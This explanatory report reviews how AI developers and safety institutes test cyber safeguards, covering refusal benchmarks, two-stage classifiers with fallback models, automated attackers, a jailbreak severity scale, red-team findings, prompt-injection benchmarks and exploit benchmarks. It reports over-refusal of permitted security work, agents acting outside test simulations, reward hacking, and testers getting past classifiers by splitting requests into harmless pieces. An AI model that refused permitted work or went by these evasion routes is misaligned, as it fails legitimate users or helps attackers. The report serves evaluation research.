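Government institutes have run into the same difficulties. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by members of an international network of AI safety institutes. The report is from January 2026, but the European Commission had already written about the tests in July 2025, in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the main purpose was to study testing methods rather than the models.

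The cybersecurity strand measured capability, not refusal. Institutes in the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, identified only as E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode. The agents attempted each task ten times, and the testers varied one setting at a time.

The two models failed in different ways. Under the standard instructions, Model F explicitly gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E did so in fewer than 10%. Model E often kept going without making progress. In 28.9% of its runs, it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. It reached its text limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, and doubling that limit hardly helped.

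Giving up is easy to mistake for refusing. In one of the rare cases where Model E gave up, it wrote that it was "unable to assist you further with this task". A detector that searches for phrases of inability could count that as a refusal, though the agent had run out of ideas. An evaluator would need to read the earlier steps to tell the difference.

The test environment can also cause failures. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or unavailable services in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode runs and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Many of the affected tasks were still solvable by another route, so the environment may not have caused all of these failures. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is possible and considering whether to exclude those where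 agents repeatedly fail because of such bugs. Without this check, a refusal benchmark could count failures caused by broken tools as restraint.

They also recommend trying different settings on a few tasks before the full test. One of the two models did worse at higher temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The report identifies this model as Model E in its analysis but Model F in its summary. The detailed results support E.

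A single run of each test would often have been misleading, because about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F) had both successes and failures over ten attempts. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that the CRF Benchmark's five trials were a reasonable number. Changing the agents' instructions had no significant overall effect on success. Refusal seems to be much more sensitive to wording, so a refusal benchmark probably needs more varied instructions than a capability test does.

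The exercise's other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, did measure safety. In many Farsi runs, agents began a harmful task but only partly completed it because they could not operate the tools. The Canadian team that analysed these runs expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Across languages, one LLM judge disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge labelled a run an "outright refusal" even though its output included the fact that the agent had started the harmful task.

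Jones and colleagues do not report comparing their judges with human labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged proficiency, was also one of the eight models tested. An error rate like those in the joint exercise would matter a great deal here, because the judge found refusals in only 18 of 800 runs. Those 18 would be easy to check by hand, but someone would also have to sample the other 782 for refusals the judge missed.

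There is still no agreed international standard for this kind of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes both refusal testing and evaluations of agents from its scope, but some of its advice still applies. It recommends checking LLM judges against human labels on a representative sample and reading the transcripts of failed runs for subtle refusals. It also recommends reporting any sign that a model detected it was being tested, since this may change the model's behavior, and notes that a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

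## Developers' tests before release, with and without added safeguards

Outside researchers usually have to test an AI product as a whole, but its developer can test the model and its safeguards separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards.

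Pogorelec reports that in early testing across Anthropic's own products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. The drop could come from fewer false alarms or from more harmful requests getting through, and testers can't tell which from a count of blocks. To check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before, they need requests already labelled harmful or harmless, and people or programs that try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's system card for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes both kinds of test in detail.

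### The model without its classifiers

Claude Code is Anthropic's scaffold for programming work. To test trained refusal in it, Anthropic gives a model the usual Claude Code tools and standing instructions, leaves out the extra safeguards, and sends it 122 prompts. The model should refuse half of them because they request things that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as malware or software that monitors someone without their consent. The other 61 request sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for flaws or analysing the results of a penetration test. Anthropic runs each prompt ten times, which gives 610 runs for each half.

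The last column of the table comes from a separate test of agents that operate a computer.

| Model | Malicious Claude Code prompts refused | Permitted Claude Code prompts helped with | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of its 610 malicious runs, compared with 100 for Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 also failed to help in about 10 permitted runs, compared with 2 for Opus 5. Whether the first difference outweighs the second depends on how common malicious requests are and how much damage each one could do.

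Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious prompts, but Sonnet 5 failed on 3.1% of the permitted ones and Mythos 5 on 1.0%, so Mythos 5 was better at telling the two kinds apart. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones.

The averages hide how consistent the refusals are. A rate of 90.3% could mean that the model gives in on about six prompts nearly every time and never on the rest, or that it gives in on every prompt about one time in ten. If each attempt had an independent 90.3% chance of refusal, someone who sent the same prompt ten times would get through at least once with probability

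1 − 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 64%.

If six prompts caused nearly all the failures, a user would gain little by repeating the others but could reliably misuse the model with those six. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, so it could publish each prompt's failure rate. That would also give readers a better idea of the margin of error.

The "permitted" half of the test also gives models credit for some help that Fable's classifiers would probably block. For example, a model passes by helping to test a website for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic puts penetration testing among the high-risk activities that it blocks for general users. A model's high score for helpfulness therefore doesn't predict what help a Fable user will get.

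The agent has tools, but each test starts from one prompt, and in Anthropic's examples the harm is evident from the request itself. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would stop partway through a long job.

The computer-use test has 112 tasks, which an agent attempts in a sandbox through a graphical interface and a command line. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Few of them involve hacking, so the results are only indirect evidence about security agents. Of the four models, Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate on the malicious Claude Code prompts but the highest on these tasks. A general reluctance to act seems unlikely to explain the high rate, because Opus 5 helped with almost every permitted coding request, but Anthropic reports no scores on harmless versions of the computer tasks that could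 rule it out.

Newer models do not always score higher on these tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests.

Even the model's trained behaviour depends on the instructions it receives. In a chat test covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, Anthropic measured how often a reply to a harmful request gave no help towards the harm. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate was 94.67%, the lowest of the five models listed. With the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai, it was 99.53%, close to the best. The instructions removed about nine-tenths of the failures, while over-refusal rose only from 0% to 0.34%. A business that builds its own agent on the model has to write its own instructions and may not get the same benefit.

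Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the chat test came from questions about illegal drugs rather than hacking. But in some of the failures, the model refused the explicit request and then gave practical details close to it, a pattern that could matter in security work too. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted these replies as failures, even though many discouraged the harm.

Anthropic's policy experts also reviewed longer conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who gradually steered Mythos 5.1 towards harm. They found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. These failures would be the most worrying in an agent that works for hours, and the Claude Code test is poorly suited to finding them.

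### The classifier and the weaker model behind it

Fable's cyber safeguards have worked in two stages since the first version in June, as SC Media reported at the time. The first stage is a probe that detects cybersecurity-related traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The classifier examines the flagged traffic and considers the probe's verdict when deciding whether to block it.

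The usual measure of such a detector is recall, the share of harmful examples that it catches. With two stages,

recall = (share of harmful exchanges the probe flags) × (share of those that the classifier blocks).

Suppose the probe flagged 99% of harmful exchanges and the classifier blocked 98% of those. Recall would be about 97%. The classifier never sees what the probe misses, so the probe needs to be very sensitive. It can afford many false alarms, because the same multiplication applies to harmless traffic. If the probe flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier blocked a tenth of those, users would lose only 0.5% of their harmless requests. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

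To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long agentic tasks because it believes they make widespread abuse possible. The training therefore includes the kind of long task that is missing from the short Claude Code prompts.

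Anthropic tested the finished classifiers on harmful examples from every category it blocks for general users. It reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they reached the top of the scale. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise the kinds of request Anthropic anticipated, but much weaker evidence that they recognise unanticipated ones. A saturated test also can't show whether the next version is better.

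According to Poireault, when Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This shows that Anthropic had fixed a known weakness, but the next attacker would presumably try a different technique, and the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block that.

The source of the test examples can also make a detector look better than it is. For a test on searches for software flaws, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to sample real traffic and had a language model grade it. If the probes chose what entered the sample, it would lack harmful requests that the probes don't flag, which a probe-based safeguard is also most likely to miss. The test did find a difference between products. Sonnet 5's safeguards failed to catch all the prohibited searches of compiled programs.

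When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, the system on most interfaces passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that may help or refuse. Pogorelec reports that blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 also go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. An evaluator who records only whether the user got help could therefore attribute Opus 4.8's help or refusal to Fable.

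The classifiers fired throughout the cyber capability tests and triggered the fallback, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, and reports capability results only for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. This argument is convincing for users who make their requests openly, as in the capability tests, but for users who disguise what they want, it depends on how hard the classifiers are to evade.

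The fallback also affects tests of other kinds of safety, because scores published under Fable's name partly reflect another model's behavior. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers to build a benchmark of planted instructions, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. A classifier switched 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and about half of its coding runs, to Opus 4.8. For the original Fable 5, the share was 60%.

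The fallback made little difference to this result. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 took over and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Five successes are too few to detect a modest difference between the two models. The fallback could matter more in a test of harmful requests from users, where refusals are more common.

### An automated attacker

Attackers change their approach when a safeguard blocks them, and a fixed list of harmful examples can't reproduce this. Anthropic therefore also tests its safeguards against an automated attacker, in an evaluation called rewind-attacker. The attacker is a helpful-only language model instructed to act like a human red-teamer. It can call the safeguarded model up to 400 times in each attempt. It learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

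Each task runs in an isolated container and has a concrete goal. The tasks cover ransomware, large-scale data theft, exploitation of known flaws, remote control of compromised machines, and software that copies itself. When an attempt ends, a program checks whether the attacker achieved the goal.

This test measures whether the attacker ends up with a working attack, which is quite different from a refusal rate. The safeguards may let through a hundred suspicious replies and still succeed if the attacker can't turn them into a working attack, or they may block 399 calls and fail on the last. Because a program checks the outcome, the score depends less on an LLM judge's opinion of what counts as harmful.

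Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had changed the test since its previous report, so it ran the older models again, and these results are not comparable with those in earlier system cards. The new test has stronger isolation and a monitor for agents that try to break out. Anthropic also removed two tasks, added seven, and upgraded the model that looks for reward hacking, in which the attacker satisfies the automated check without doing what the task intended. Each model now gets eight runs.

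The test conditions favour the attacker in some ways. Real users may not know exactly when or why a safeguard was triggered, and Anthropic also uses offline monitoring, which might detect an account that triggered hundreds of blocks. In other ways, they favour the safeguards. An organised group could make far more than 400 attempts, and an automated attacker tries only the strategies it generates, so every model will look robust if the range of those strategies is narrow.

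It is also hard to know how much the model under test contributed to a successful attack, because the attacker may be able to do some of the tasks alone. The automated check confirms that the goal was met, but not which model did the work. Running the same attacker without access to the safeguarded model would show how many goals it can reach by itself. Anthropic doesn't describe such a control, although its search for reward hacking might catch some of these cases.

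### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Counting successful attacks gives the same weight to one that reveals a textbook fact as to one that produces a working weapon. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners developing it. Anthropic hopes a shared standard will help developers decide which findings to deal with first and describe risks to governments consistently.

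The draft rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns expertise in security, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker valuable help but require a lot of prompting skill to reproduce.

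Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from informational to critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but they may not lower it.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that nothing else could find the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have helped attackers a great deal. The same discovery would not help them today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

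Severity on this scale therefore doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, and neither does discoverability. A technique that took months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability if its finder keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but two models with equally weak safeguards could get different ratings because only one model's jailbreak leaked.

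Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is easy to find and weaponise, and that works across many tasks on a model offering high uplift. That is a demanding standard, and Anthropic does not say here how many less severe jailbreaks there may be.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards before release. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on this and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each of its tasks required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task, and they found no universal jailbreak.

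The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was an ordinary case of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers used decomposition, so Fable 5.1 received only requests that were each defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps that turned the material into an attack.

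When the testers stated their overall objective, the safeguards blocked them. In the ten sessions, Fable 5.1 never received the objective or the target, and Anthropic's policy allowed every request that the model answered. Even with 100% recall and no over-refusal, four of the sessions would still have ended with a working exploit.

Making the classifier better at judging single requests wouldn't fix this. Assessing a user's requests together, as Linder and colleagues recommend, might help more, but a developer can't see what the user sends to another company's model. In these four sessions, the decisive part of the work came from a second model, so Fable 5.1's record would have contained only the harmless part.

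How much these four exploits matter depends on what the testers could have achieved without Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the approaches worked only for particular tasks and took a lot of manual effort, and it expects weaker models to produce comparable results without help. If that is right, the capability gain is zero and the draft scale would rate the four sessions as informational. If Fable 5.1 saved the testers much of the work, the rating would be higher. Giving similar testers the same tasks and number of hours with only a weaker model would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report such a control.

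The other outside tests found less. The company 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and could not produce anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. It called the refusals in cyber tasks "consistently restrictive".

Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, its own automated attacker, which it trains on a wide range of red-teaming strategies. Gray Swan created 24 scenarios, each with one file of code containing a known flaw. Shade got the model to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic's policy allows. Shade did not get the model to produce a working exploit. Under a stricter policy on demonstrations, some of these runs would count as failures of the safeguards.

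No exploits in 24 scenarios is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were drawn at random from a larger set, the result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. Gray Swan also used Shade to try to extract information through chat, with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. This produced useful information for two dual-use queries and no harmful ones. The chat test was larger, but it measured what the model would explain rather than what an agent would do.

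These tests suggest that a skilled team with a couple of weeks would find it difficult to get a complete attack out of Fable 5.1. They provide much less evidence about what a well-funded group could do with months to spend. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also combines trained refusal with outside safeguards, but it reports the results differently. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely on harmful requests in agentic settings, such as those involving violent attack planning and fraud. It also tested both models on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, and Astra was better at responding safely to harmful requests and at avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones.

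Astra can't have improved on both measures just by becoming stricter. OpenAI says Astra also improved in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, which the Claude Code prompts mostly leave out. These results show that Astra is better than Sol, but not whether it is safer than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested on different requests. The developers also measure different things: OpenAI grades how safe a response is, while Anthropic's agent tests report refusals.

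OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and added misuse protections and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also retrospectively tested older safeguards against a real case, which it calls the Hugging Face incident, and believes the production safeguards of the time would have prevented it. Replaying a real failure avoids the artificiality of an invented task, but showing that a safeguard would have prevented one known incident is easier than showing that it will prevent future ones.

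Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give only a small group of testers the model's most advanced cybersecurity features. Like Anthropic, OpenAI would offer the public a more restricted version. Anyone reporting a test of Astra therefore has to specify which kind of access the tester had. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake.

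Axios reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers but still added safeguards, because the model was getting closer to the higher one. The companies define their levels differently, so the labels don't show which model is more dangerous. Mowshowitz complains that, after gathering the data, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold based on "vibes", though he thinks most of these decisions turn out well.

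Gray Swan's test of planted instructions is one of the few here that covers several developers' models. When an attacker could make up to 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Even this comparison is inexact. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their blocking classifiers but without their special protections against planted instructions. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards.

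## Measuring how much capability an agent adds for an attacker

A safeguard matters most when the model behind it could give an attacker something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Researchers call this added capability uplift. Developers rely heavily on it when deciding who can use a model, but nearly all the published evidence on cyber uplift comes from tests in which an agent worked without a human attacker.

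### What uplift compares

AI safety researchers use "uplift" for an increase in human capability that results from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Measuring it means comparing what people achieve with the model against what the same people would have achieved otherwise. For a group attempting one task,

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with the best alternative).

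Suppose a novice succeeds at a task 5% of the time with a search engine and free security tools, and 40% of the time with an agent. A professional succeeds at the same task 85% of the time without the agent and 90% with it. In this invented example, the agent's uplift is 35 percentage points for the novice but only five for the professional. The professional might still finish in a day instead of a week, so researchers also need to specify whether they are measuring success, time, cost or the number of targets.

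The best alternative available to an attacker also changes over time. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, roughly matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. On tasks like these, Mythos 5 has therefore lost most of any advantage it gave an attacker over freely downloadable models, even though Mythos 5 itself hasn't changed.

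A refusal rate doesn't measure either of the two success rates in the formula. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra is also much better than Sol at developing exploits. Whether Astra would help an attacker more than Sol would depends on what Astra provides in the 8.5% of replies that weren't refusals, how easily the attacker can get more of these replies, and what the attacker could have done without them.

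A capability benchmark comes closer to measuring what an agent adds for an attacker, because it measures what the agent can do, but it tests the agent without a human. A person might help an agent that is stuck, so the agent's score could understate what the two could do together. A high score can also indicate little added capability if any attacker could already do the tasks with ordinary tools.

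### Why testers turn safeguards off

If a model refuses a capability task, it scores zero, just as it would if it had tried and failed. If refusals are unrelated to how hard the tasks are,

measured score = (1 − refusal rate) × (score when the model tries).

A model that refuses 30% of the tasks and solves half of the others would score 35%. Someone who got around the refusals would have a model considerably more capable than its score indicates.

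Testers therefore remove as many refusals as they can. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, because it considers the underlying capability most relevant to its risk assessment. OpenAI reports that AISI disabled the cyber classifiers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's test conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet. Agents in some of AISI's tests acted outside the simulation, so removing safeguards has its own risks.

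Turning off a classifier leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A helpful-only model lacks those refusals, though the training that produces it might also change its skill a little. If the model has its ordinary training, the wording of the tasks can affect its score. Mythos 5.1 refused about 90% of openly malicious coding prompts with no classifier present, so it might score badly on a capability test that described the tasks as crimes.

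To measure what the public can do with a product, an evaluator needs to test it with every safeguard on. Comparing those results with results from tests with safeguards off causes problems. OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra, for example, reflect the access it gives approved security users, not the default configuration.

### Benchmarks for building exploits

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. The research group Epoch AI similarly says that early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits, because both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May.

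*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets the vulnerable version of V8, a description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns to build an exploit, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. V8's normal defences stay on.

Lee and Brumley score progress with 16 flags in five stages. The stages are reaching the faulty code, triggering the fault, gaining some control inside the sandbox that V8 uses to contain damage, extending that control beyond the sandbox, and running code of the agent's choosing. Programs check every flag over three rounds, using random values that change each round. An agent gets credit only if its work succeeds in all three rounds, so it can't pass by claiming success or memorising one answer.

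The table shows some of the results from May. For each stage, it gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which at least one of three runs got that far.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the fault | Control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
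| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stages between triggering the fault and completing the exploit separate these models much better than either endpoint alone. Mythos Preview would be moderately ahead of GPT-5.5 if triggering the fault counted as success, while Haiku and GPT-5.5 would both score zero if only complete exploits counted.

Refusals by the other models might explain part of Mythos Preview's lead. Lee and Brumley accessed Mythos Preview through a collaboration agreement but used the other models through public services, where the developers' safeguards could have been active. An automated audit searched the transcripts for explicit refusals, but it would miss a model that stopped early without one. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the software prompted models to continue when they stopped. Opus 4.7 still gained control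 inside the sandbox on the same number of flaws, so early stopping probably wasn't what limited it. GPT-5.5 rose from 13 flaws to 22. Gemini fell from 16 to 8, partly because its runs had about three times as many service failures.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54%. Anthropic tested it on each flaw five times without encouragement and five times with it, and the model captured an average of 11.8 flags without encouragement and 12.6 with it. Mythos Preview's earlier score was 18 of 41 flaws, or 44%, but Lee and Brumley counted a flaw if any of three runs succeeded, so the two percentages aren't comparable. On those 18 flaws, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of the three runs, so its success rate per run was below 44% and the improvement is larger than the difference between the two percentages.

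GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench less than four months after Lee and Brumley published it. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen material about the flaws it tests during training, so it built a private set of 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Its results on the newer set are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, although OpenAI's own staff chose the flaws and ran the test.

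*ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range of software. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. (Anthropic describes a version with 869.) The agent gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to read a secret that it should not be able to reach. Scoring is therefore pass or fail. An agent sometimes obtains the secret through another flaw, so an LLM judge checks whether it used the intended one. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the model being tested.

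Lee and Brumley object to ExploitGym's use of a time limit. The number of turns models completed in the two hours allowed varied by a factor of about eight, so a slow service could make a capable model look weak. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare models' skill, but speed also matters to an attacker in a hurry, and Anthropic reports results for both two and six hours. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5.

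Anthropic's own tests suggest that recent progress has been mostly in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In its OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source software and has to find a flaw and develop it as far as possible. In its Firefox 147 test, the model gets crashes that an earlier model found and has to produce a working exploit.

| Model | Found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | Top grade for exploitation (OSS-Fuzz) | Full exploit (Firefox 147) |
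|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws. Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade on about 2% of the OSS-Fuzz targets but produced full exploits in 98% of the Firefox runs. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, so the 98% rate does not apply to attacks on a real user's browser.

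### Simulated networks

Breaking into an organisation takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to explore the network, move between machines and recover from mistakes. A cyber range is a simulated network where people, and now agents, can practise such attacks.

AISI's early ranges were small and undefended, and the agent started with a foothold inside. One range, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from spring 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and AISI thought the models would have done better with more tokens.

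AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

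Several features of the range made the attack easier than AISI intended or than it would usually be. Automated protection was running on the machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems more directly than the designers had planned. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use, though it isn't obvious whether adding them would help the attacker or the defender.

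AISI notes that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human directing the agent could all improve the results. As Zorz points out, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is strong evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack on a reasonably well-built network without expert help, but only indirect evidence about what any particular attacker would gain.

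Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* to reflect more closely how attacks unfold. It studies real incidents, maps the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new environments around similar decisions. The benchmark includes tests of single skills, single paths through an attack, and full campaigns with several possible paths. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how suspicious they are, and monitoring tools that react to what the agent does. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also means outsiders can't check them.

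Irregular wants CyScenarioBench to distinguish models that speed up capable attackers from those that let new people become attackers. This is the right distinction for uplift, but the published results are success rates for agents working alone. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 59% on the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 long scenarios. An agent that can run a whole campaign could presumably also talk a beginner through one, but the test didn't include any beginners. With only ten scenarios, the average also depends a lot on which incidents Irregular picked.

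Irregular also tested Astra on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI reports that in expert-led sessions, Astra broke through a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Zero Energy was also described as "hardened". The testers seem to mean different things by the word, so a reader has to check which defences were running.

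### Comparisons with professionals

Comparing models with human experts makes these scores easier to interpret. AISI estimates how long an expert would take to complete each of a set of smaller, self-contained tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months.

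AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more every time, even with a tight token limit, so the method is no longer much use for measuring the limits of the best models' abilities.

A time horizon is also a poor guide to uplift, because it is the same whoever uses the agent. If an agent reliably does a job that takes an expert eight hours, it saves that expert at most eight hours, minus the time spent supervising it. A novice using the same agent could get a job done that they could never have done alone.

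Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested agents and professionals on the same live enterprise network, which is far more realistic than a simulation because nobody designed it to be solvable. Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost.

The conditions still differed from those of a real attack. Participants actively worked for at most ten hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The IT team knew about the test and approved actions that it would normally have blocked. There were also too few participants for proper statistical tests, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

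Refusals are a problem for this design as well, because ranking agents by their findings would place one that declined to test the network alongside those that tried and found nothing. But for a security team deciding what to buy, a product that refuses authorised work is less useful than one that does it.

Measuring uplift requires comparing a person who has the agent with a similar person who doesn't, but even a perfect version of this study would compare an agent with a person. An agent as good as a professional could greatly expand what a novice can do, while giving an experienced criminal group the equivalent of one more employee.

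### Trials with people

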